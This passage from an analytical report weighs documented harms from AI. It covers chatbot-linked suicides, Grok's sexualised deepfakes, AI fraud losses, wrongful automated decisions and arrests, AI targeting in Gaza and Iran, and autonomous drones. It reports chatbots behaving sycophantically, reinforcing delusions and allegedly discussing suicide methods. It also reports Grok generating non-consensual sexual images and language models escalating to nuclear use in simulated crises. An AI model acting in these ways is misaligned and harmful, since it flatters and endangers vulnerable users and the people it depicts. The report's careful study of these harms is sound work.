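Before a harm enters a database, someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it, and whoever runs the database has to find the report and accept it as relevant. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a series of filters. If each of the six let through half the cases, one in 64 would reach the database. Harms to some victims are also more likely to get through than harms to others. A shocking answer from an American chatbot can make the news within hours, whereas a credit-scoring program that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never do so.

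Deliberate harm is especially hard to count because attackers hide what they do and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that public data were insufficient to determine whether AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful per attack. Even when a fraud is discovered, investigators may not know which tool the criminals used. According to Booth, the AI developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023.

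The same researchers looked for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD's monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. Using OpenAI's published figures, they estimated that chatbots had failed in this way in about 4 million conversations with American users that year. These numbers measure different things, since a bad reply need not lead to an injury, and the estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Even so, the monitor's press-based count was about 25 times the number of individual cases, and it missed nearly all of the underlying failures.

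### Driverless cars and net harm

An incident database can list the crashes that driverless cars have, but not the ones they avoid. To find the net effect, one has to compare them with human drivers over the same distance. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the largest such comparison. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026:

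| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, this comes to roughly 180 injury crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 1,020. The gross figure is 180 crashes, and the net figure is a reduction of about 840. Both figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

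Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers, using mandatory reports to the regulator for its own crashes and police records from the same areas for human ones. It adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The comparison leaves out motorways and doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive one. Waymo doesn't give a separate result for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically reliable one.

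Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes that they judged an ordinary driver would not report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. A modest error in judging which scrapes to remove would not erase a gap this large. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the crash rate was 4% higher.

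Neither comparison covers driverless cars in general. Waymo's competitors must report their crashes but not their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. Outsiders might not be able to tell if one of these companies had a much worse record.

The net effect also depends on which journeys driverless cars replace. If Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. Waymo argues only that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service increased crashes, so its case is stronger than it claims for passengers who would otherwise have driven or taken an ordinary taxi. But when a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, the trip replaces no human driving, so it adds a small risk of a crash however good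 the software is.

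## Harm to individuals already on record

Researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate per mile with that of human drivers, but nobody has a comparable benchmark for chatbots, fake images, cloned voices or automated decisions. The evidence that these have gravely hurt people comes from court filings, charities' counts, complaints to the police and official inquiries. Most of it shows that someone suffered more clearly than it shows how much AI contributed.

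### Suicides and psychotic episodes after long chatbot use

Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This makes chatbots prone to flattery, known as sycophancy. It is harmless when someone wants praise for a poem, but dangerous when a man in a manic episode believes he has uncovered a conspiracy, because the chatbot may develop the theory with him for hours, whereas a friend would get worried or need to sleep. Long conversations seem to be the riskiest. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on.

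That month the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. They allege that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI replied in court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can repeatedly urge someone to seek help and still do harm in its other messages.

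*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. They allege, for example, that the products encouraged suicide and delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and were designed to imitate emotion to keep people talking. On the same day, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four private suits in San Francisco, adding to a dozen earlier ones, many of which a California court is handling together. One of the new cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

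Families have also sued other AI companies. In November 2026, parents sued Google over their daughter's conversations with its chatbot Gemini (Euronews, *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide*, 2026). Character.AI, a startup whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. A settlement does not determine whether the chatbot caused the death. By October the company was bankrupt, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

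In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures count users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused it. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal.

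The same problem affects the individual cases. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a third of them used chatbots, some 16,000 chatbot users would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would leave disturbing transcripts. The people most likely to confide in a chatbot are also more likely than average to be isolated or ill already. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a case with a typical difficulty. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions, but he had bipolar disorder, which can by itself bring on both delusions and suicide attempts. To decide whether ChatGPT made his delusions worse, a court has to guess how the episode would have gone without it.

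A chatbot can contribute to harm even when the victim was already vulnerable, just as handing a drink to a recovering alcoholic can contribute to a relapse. But the victim's vulnerability means that transcripts alone can rarely settle whether the chatbot caused the harm. They are most persuasive when the chatbot supplied something specific that the person then acted on. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If it did, the link between the advice and her death is fairly direct, though we would still need to know whether she would have reduced the dose anyway.

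Studies of larger groups are inconclusive. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues at Aarhus University searched the health records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. That is probably an undercount, because doctors seldom ask about chatbots, but the notes record only clinicians' impressions. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

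The best evidence of benefit is a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. Among 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, those who got the chatbot improved much more over eight weeks than those on a waiting list. Therabot's makers trained it on therapeutic conversations, and staff watched for signs of danger, so the result doesn't carry over to a general chatbot that flatters a teenager through the night. Still, the trial makes it harder to assume that chatbots increase suicide overall. They might prevent more deaths than they cause, but nobody has the data to tell.

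It would be surprising if none of the alleged cases were real, given how specific some of the transcripts are. On the five-level scale of Saeri and colleagues, the deaths currently count as "substantial". Rating them "severe" would require showing that chatbots had caused about a hundred deaths, and the evidence is still far too weak to show that.

### Sexual deepfakes and AI-made images of child abuse

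AI clearly made the images in the next group of cases. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X began offering image editing through Grok, the chatbot of his AI company xAI. Users could alter a photo of a real person with an instruction as short as "put her in a bikini", according to SpaceDaily, and Grok posted the results publicly. People had been able to fake such pictures for decades, but they needed some skill or at least a specialised app. Grok let them do it on the same site where people posted photos and would see the results.

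The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a random sample that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that the center drew 20,000 images from the more than 4.6 million Grok posted in that period and classified them with the help of AI. It judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million such images of women over nine days, so the order of magnitude looks right.

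The Center's estimate for children, 23,338 images, is less certain because it implies that the sample contained only about 101 of them. Chance alone could put the true total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that the Center did not look at the original photos or the prompts and did not establish who had consented. Some of the 3 million pictures may therefore show people who asked for them, or people who don't exist. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but a count of sexualised images can't support that claim, because "sexualised" is a broader term than "illegal". Even if only one in ten of the 3 million showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be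 300,000 violations in less than two weeks.

According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X limited the feature to paying users on January 8–9 and restricted it further on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in images after that. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

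The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, has tracked AI-made material for longer. It found 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The type of material changed much more than the total. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so still images must have fallen from about 7,000 to about 4,500. In the first half of 2026 the IWF found 6,310 still images, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). The 2025 figure was unusually low, but at the same pace 2026 would also end well above 2024.

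Only 491 of the 312,030 reports that the IWF confirmed in 2025, about one in 640, contained realistic AI images, according to its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) reports that the IWF put 65% of AI videos in the most extreme category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos. These figures depend on where the IWF's analysts look, so they are a better guide to how the material is changing than to how much of it exists.

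UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. From their answers, UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in those countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In the worst-affected countries, the share was 1 in 25. The samples represent each country well, but children may not know how a picture was made. In Britain, children made 420 reports of faked sexual images of themselves to a helpline in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may not involve AI.

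A fake image can harm the child it shows even though the physical abuse in it never happened. Classmates who pass around a convincing fake of a 13-year-old girl humiliate her much as a real photo would, and she can't get every copy back. Some of the videos also reuse footage of children who really were abused, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, so people whose abuse ended years ago become victims again. The argument that fakes are less harmful than real images is stronger when the children don't exist. UNICEF argues that these images still normalise abuse, feed demand and make it harder for the police to find real victims, but it doesn't estimate how much.

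Little of this harm shows up in the severity scale's columns for deaths and money, so its level depends on the columns for human rights and privacy. If UNICEF's estimate is even roughly right, over a million children suffered a serious violation that nobody can fully undo, and "severe" seems a fair label for the total. Lawmakers have treated it as serious, and since December 2, 2026 the EU has banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent. Vergnolle argues that the EU's existing law on online platforms should already have prevented the Grok episode, and that the European Commission's investigation of it will test whether anyone enforces that law.

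### Fraud and impersonation

It is hard to know when criminals have used AI to commit fraud. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call in which everyone else, including the finance chief, was a deepfake. Arup could investigate what had happened, but someone who loses their savings to a stranger on a messaging app may never find out whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

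The FBI first published a separate figure for AI in its report on 2025. FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints with AI-related information and losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.9 billion in all. The losses are very unevenly spread:

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
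| Fake business emails | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

The voice-cloning call from a relative in trouble, probably the best-known AI fraud, belongs to a group of "distress" scams that cost victims only about $5 million. Most of the money went on investment fraud, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to make a celebrity appear to recommend a fund. (The AI-related losses for the separate types of crime add up to only about $799 million, so some complaints presumably have no listed type.)

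A complaint counts as AI-related if the person who filed it mentioned AI, so the count can miss some cases and wrongly include others. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud don't realise AI was involved, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". But other victims may assume that any fluent message or odd-looking video was made with AI, and some may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling shares in a fake AI trading robot, which can be done without AI. So $893 million is probably a floor for losses in frauds where criminals used AI, but not for losses that AI caused, since many of these criminals would have defrauded someone without it.

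UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, reported losses of £1.17 billion to payment fraud in 2024. It sorted them by the kind of trick, such as investment fraud or impersonating the police, and not by whether the criminals used AI. That is arguably the more honest practice when a bank can't tell, but it leaves no British figure to check the American total against.

Even so, the American total supports fairly firmly the conclusion that losses from AI have reached the "severe" level, which starts at $100 million. AI would need to be responsible for only about a ninth of the $893 million in reported losses to reach that level, and for a smaller share if unreported losses were included. The catastrophic level, at $100 billion, is more than a hundred times the reported total.

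The losses were also ruinous for some victims. People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 each. A few very large losses may have raised that average, but a pensioner who loses close to that much usually has no working years left to earn it back.

### Wrongful decisions by automated systems

In the oldest of these cases, from 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a non-generative model trained on past applications to assign risk scores to applications for childcare benefit. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), having a foreign nationality raised an applicant's score, and the officials who reviewed the riskiest applications by hand could not see why the model had picked them. As the authority applied the law, officials could demand back the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros,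 over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and promised each of them at least €30,000. That comes to a minimum of about €1.2 billion, which puts the financial harm alone in the "severe" band. The authorities also took more than a thousand children of affected families into care, a count that includes any they would have taken anyway.

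It is far less clear how much of this the model caused. Many parents came under suspicion because investigators suspected their childcare agency and went after all its customers at once. The ruinous repayments came from a harsh reading of the law, which would have been just as harsh on a family chosen at random. The model contributed by disproportionately selecting people with foreign passports for this treatment, and nobody has published a reliable count of the victims it selected.

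Whether Australia's Robodebt scandal counts as a harm from AI depends on the definition. A government computer spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and accused them of overclaiming benefits if the result didn't match what they had reported each fortnight. People with irregular work could therefore be accused even if they had reported their income correctly. A federal court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The calculation was division by 26, which a clerk could do on paper. Robodebt is not AI under the EU's AI Act, which requires that an AI system "infers" how to produce its output and whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Dutch model does meet the Act's definition.

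That seems the right place to draw the line, because otherwise every spreadsheet would count as AI and the claim that AI is dangerous would become trivial. But the exclusion also weakens the claim, because it shows that long division can do this much damage when a government acts on the results automatically. The danger in both schemes may have come from the automation and the missing right of appeal, and the learning may have added rather little.

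The software's role is often easier to isolate in wrongful arrests that follow a face recognition match. The police submit a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the program returns the most similar faces from a database that may hold millions. The bigger the database, the more likely it is to contain an innocent person who looks very much like the suspect. If detectives then show that person's photo to a witness, the witness may well pick it out because of the same resemblance. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face match, and found that officers had often skipped basic checks such as asking for an alibi.

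Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, is a more recent and much graver case. Detectives in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a false identity card to take money from banks, and face recognition software led them to Lipps. Federal marshals arrested her in July 2025. According to WDAY, a North Dakota broadcaster, she spent more than five months in jail before her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time, and she lost her home and her car. Although human eyewitnesses also send innocent people to jail, this arrest almost certainly would not have happened without the software. Nobody in Fargo knew Lipps, and without the match the police would have had no reason to look for their suspect about a thousand miles away. The detectives are still to blame for not checking.

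Eight or ten known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches police run, and some of those searches help catch guilty people. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because defendants often never learn that software picked them out, but there is no evidence that the harm is above the "substantial" level.

### Which version of the claim the record supports

The mildest version of the claim, that present-day AI gravely harms some people, no longer depends on a forecast. Lipps's case meets all four premises of the argument: the software could produce a match, the arrest would not have happened without it, five months in jail is a grave loss of liberty, and no step needed superintelligence. The case of the children in the Grok images is nearly as clear. The chatbot deaths would be a worse harm if proved, but the mildest version doesn't depend on them.

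The record gives much less support to the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and the Dutch affair could each reasonably be rated "severe", but only if the harm is added up across many separate victims, and in the Dutch case only if a good part of the damage is attributed to the model. None of them is a single incident of the kind that California's law requires, and none comes near the catastrophic level of the five-level scale.

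These harms also grow only about as fast as the number of people who use or encounter the systems. Over a billion people now use AI, so the total suffering could still be great. But an argument that present-day AI could cause a catastrophe has to rest on harms that can spread from one victim to the next, as a war can.

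## AI in war

Three military uses of AI raise different problems. Targeting software sifts intelligence and proposes what to attack, but people approve each strike. Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. AI could help nuclear forces detect missile launches or advise their commanders. Targeting software has the best-documented record. The nuclear danger is far larger, but the case for it rests on reasoning, past accidents and simulations.

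### How human review can become a formality

Targeting software combines satellite pictures, drone video, intercepted calls and older intelligence files to rank the places or people an army might attack. An officer then reviews each proposal. To catch a mistake, the officer needs time and information that the software didn't use. If both rely on the same outdated file, the review is unlikely to catch its errors. People also tend to trust a computer that has usually been right. Reviewers may feel pressure to hurry as well, because a commander who wants 1,000 targets by morning will notice delays sooner than mistakes.

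Targeting software proposes targets much faster than people can check them. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Researchers at CSET reported in 2024 that a US Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a warning from Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that operators now have very little time to check that a target is legitimate.

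The most detailed allegations of this kind concern Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean the system had wrongly marked 3,700 people, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

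The Israeli army denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says its analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Prospect presents the figure of nearly 37,000 as fact, but that number, like the 20 seconds and the 10%, rests on the word of anonymous officers, and no outsider has been able to inspect the system. The army's and the officers' accounts conflict less than they seem to, since officers under pressure could treat a database's output as a list of targets even if the rules forbid it.

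### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, and 13,000 in the first month. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior American officials confirmed that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

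That first morning, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that at least 157 people were killed, including 120 schoolchildren. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead.

At first, some officials told the New York Times that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the school strike, as Gizmodo reported, and the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a more complicated account, which Bloomberg published in September and based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. American databases had listed the site as military for years, although by 2017 walls separated the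 school from the naval base next door, and a 2018 satellite picture showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database.

Nobody caught the error in 2026 either. The Pentagon had cut its civilian protection staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the war, had shrunk from ten people to one. Staff used Maven to draw up and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a function to Maven that looks for such inconsistencies.

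Erfan's headline therefore goes further than the evidence. People put the school on the list long before the war and failed to pass on the correction. AI most likely contributed by allowing a pace at which nobody rechecked the target, and by giving staff false confidence that something else was checking. But the cuts would have weakened the review even without AI, and a slower campaign might have hit the school from the same list. AI probably made the strike more likely, but no public evidence shows that the strike would not have happened without it.

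The deaths alone make the strike "severe" on the five-level scale, and they came from a single event, unlike the harms from the frauds and deepfakes in the previous section. Legal responsibility doesn't depend on how much AI was to blame. Experts commissioned by the UN's human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, according to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Their findings centre on two strikes that killed at least 178 civilians.

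It is even harder to say how many deaths across a whole war are due to AI. Amnesty International USA cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed by air strikes in Iran between February 28 and April 7, including 383 children. In Gaza, the health ministry has counted more than 70,000 dead since October 2023, without separating civilians from fighters. Neither count shows which strikes software first proposed, or which of those an analyst would have proposed anyway. Investigators can occasionally link AI to a named victim. Prospect reports that the monitoring group Airwars confirmed the US had used AI targeting in a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. But this doesn't show that he would have lived if people had chosen the target without AI.

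### Whether better software could spare civilians

Armies have always killed civilians by mistake. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes two later American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Human control does not guarantee restraint either. A UN commission concluded in 2025 that Russian drone pilots around Kherson had deliberately hunted civilians they could see on camera.

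Software could help in cases like Minab. A program that compared every entry on the target list with recent pictures could have detected the football pitch, without the fatigue a person would feel after checking a few hundred entries. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask for them. If he is right, the obstacle is mainly what armies choose to buy.

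Little public evidence shows how accurate the software is. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, finds that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Current versions are probably better, but a civilian in a war zone is much harder to recognise than a tank.

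More accurate targeting would not guarantee fewer deaths because, as Semafor points out, automation also lets an army carry out more strikes. The total number of mistakes can rise even while the error rate falls. The benefit of accuracy is clearest where an army has already decided how much to attack and uses the software only to check its targets.

### Weapons that attack without further approval

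Electronic jamming is the main reason for putting AI on drones in Ukraine. A pilot normally steers a small attack drone by video and loses it if the enemy jams the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A person still chooses the target, so most of these drones are only partly autonomous.

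Some systems leave more of the decision to software. Ukrainian soldiers told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that they had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times. They set the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones coordinated when each would strike. The Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Activists say that armed drones capable of striking independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Outsiders can rarely confirm such reports, because a drone's wreckage doesn't usually show whether a person chose its last target.

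Autonomous drones raise worries about mass casualties because they could be cheap and launched in large numbers. If a small drone costs $500, 10,000 of them cost $5 million, about as much as two or three Tomahawk missiles. At present, flying them all at once would take thousands of trained pilots. With full autonomy, a small team could launch them, which is why the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls such weapons potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction. If one drone in ten killed one person, the attack would kill 1,000 people. At the same rate, killing a million people, the catastrophic level on the five-level scale, would take 10 million drones and about $5 billion. A large state could afford that, and Ukraine alone already makes millions of drones a year.

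Delivering the drones is harder than buying them. Small ones fly only a few kilometres to a few tens of kilometres, so the attacker has to bring them close to their victims, and the defenders will shoot back. In September 2025 Russia launched more than 800 long-range drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night. Ukraine stopped most of them, and the attack killed only a handful of people. Many more people would die in a city without air defences, especially if the drones pursued people instead of flying at buildings. Even so, the experience in Ukraine suggests that autonomy makes it easier to kill hundreds or thousands of people well before it makes killing a million feasible.

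### What the states agreed in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties, agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted the rules to be binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement leaves the question open, according to *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026). That week the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

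The decision is still a step forward. Since 2023 an expert group had been allowed only to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Over 70 states came to support those elements as a basis for negotiation. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the final text. Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs avoided the same obstacle by negotiating separate treaties, which the United States and Russia never joined.

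The talks are also limited to weapons that can identify and attack targets themselves. They do not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve, so even a strict treaty would probably not have covered the strike on Minab.

### False alarms and nuclear weapons

A nuclear war could pass every threshold of catastrophe in this report, and a computer error has already come close to starting one. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system misidentified sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles.

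A second check matters because even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in 10 million, and that satellites raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Then about 999 alarms in 1,000 are false, even though the system is right on 99.99% of peaceful days. If a separate radar with the same error rate also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 91%, but only if the two systems fail independently. The second check also takes time, and a missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in roughly half an hour. One fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

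AI could undermine both conditions. A detection model is trained on almost no real nuclear attacks, so it might confidently misread something unusual. A government that fears the enemy's AI has located its submarines and mobile launchers may feel it must fire before it loses them, without waiting for the radar. If a planning program then assumes the satellite warning is correct and recommends a launch, the two systems will seem to agree. But both rely on the same misreading, so the chance that the attack is real is still about one in 1,000.

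No public evidence shows that any nuclear state lets AI order a launch. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement doesn't rule out this scenario, in which a human gives the order. AI might also reduce the danger by identifying false alarms, such as sunlight reflected off clouds. Nobody outside these governments knows enough about their systems to say which effect would be larger.

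### Language models in simulated crises

In a February 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out attacks on cities were rare, but no model ever gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when it faced a deadline.

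In an earlier study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Escalation is therefore not specific to Payne's rules, but both studies used models that their developers have since replaced.

It is much less clear what this implies about real governments. In a simulation, nobody dies and no general refuses an order, and the model may treat the crisis as a game to win or a story to make dramatic. Payne's study had no human players for comparison, but Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions.

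Such results are better evidence of the advice a model might give than of what a president would do with it. To study the president's decision, researchers would have to give experienced officials a model's recommendation and a few minutes to decide, then compare their choices with those of officials who had the same amount of time but no model.

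## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the leading candidates for a catastrophe involving AI that already exists. The main reason is that a handful of people, rather than an army, could release a computer worm or a pathogen, and either would then spread without further help. The other reason is that attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out, since they need only an account or a download. A hospital has to buy the model, test it and train its staff. Even Narayanan, who expects AI to change the economy slowly, doesn't think this slowness protects anyone from misuse.

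Cyberattacks and pandemics have caused large disasters without AI. The NotPetya worm, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to the White House. The World Health Organization estimates that covid-19 led to nearly 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. The harm AI adds depends on how much more likely, or how much worse, it makes such disasters.

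### The balance between attack and defence

A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals break in, but it also helps the software's maker find and fix them first, so its effect on security depends on which side gains more. The maker has the source code and can scan it before release, and a single fix can protect every customer who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw and one victim who hasn't installed the fix.

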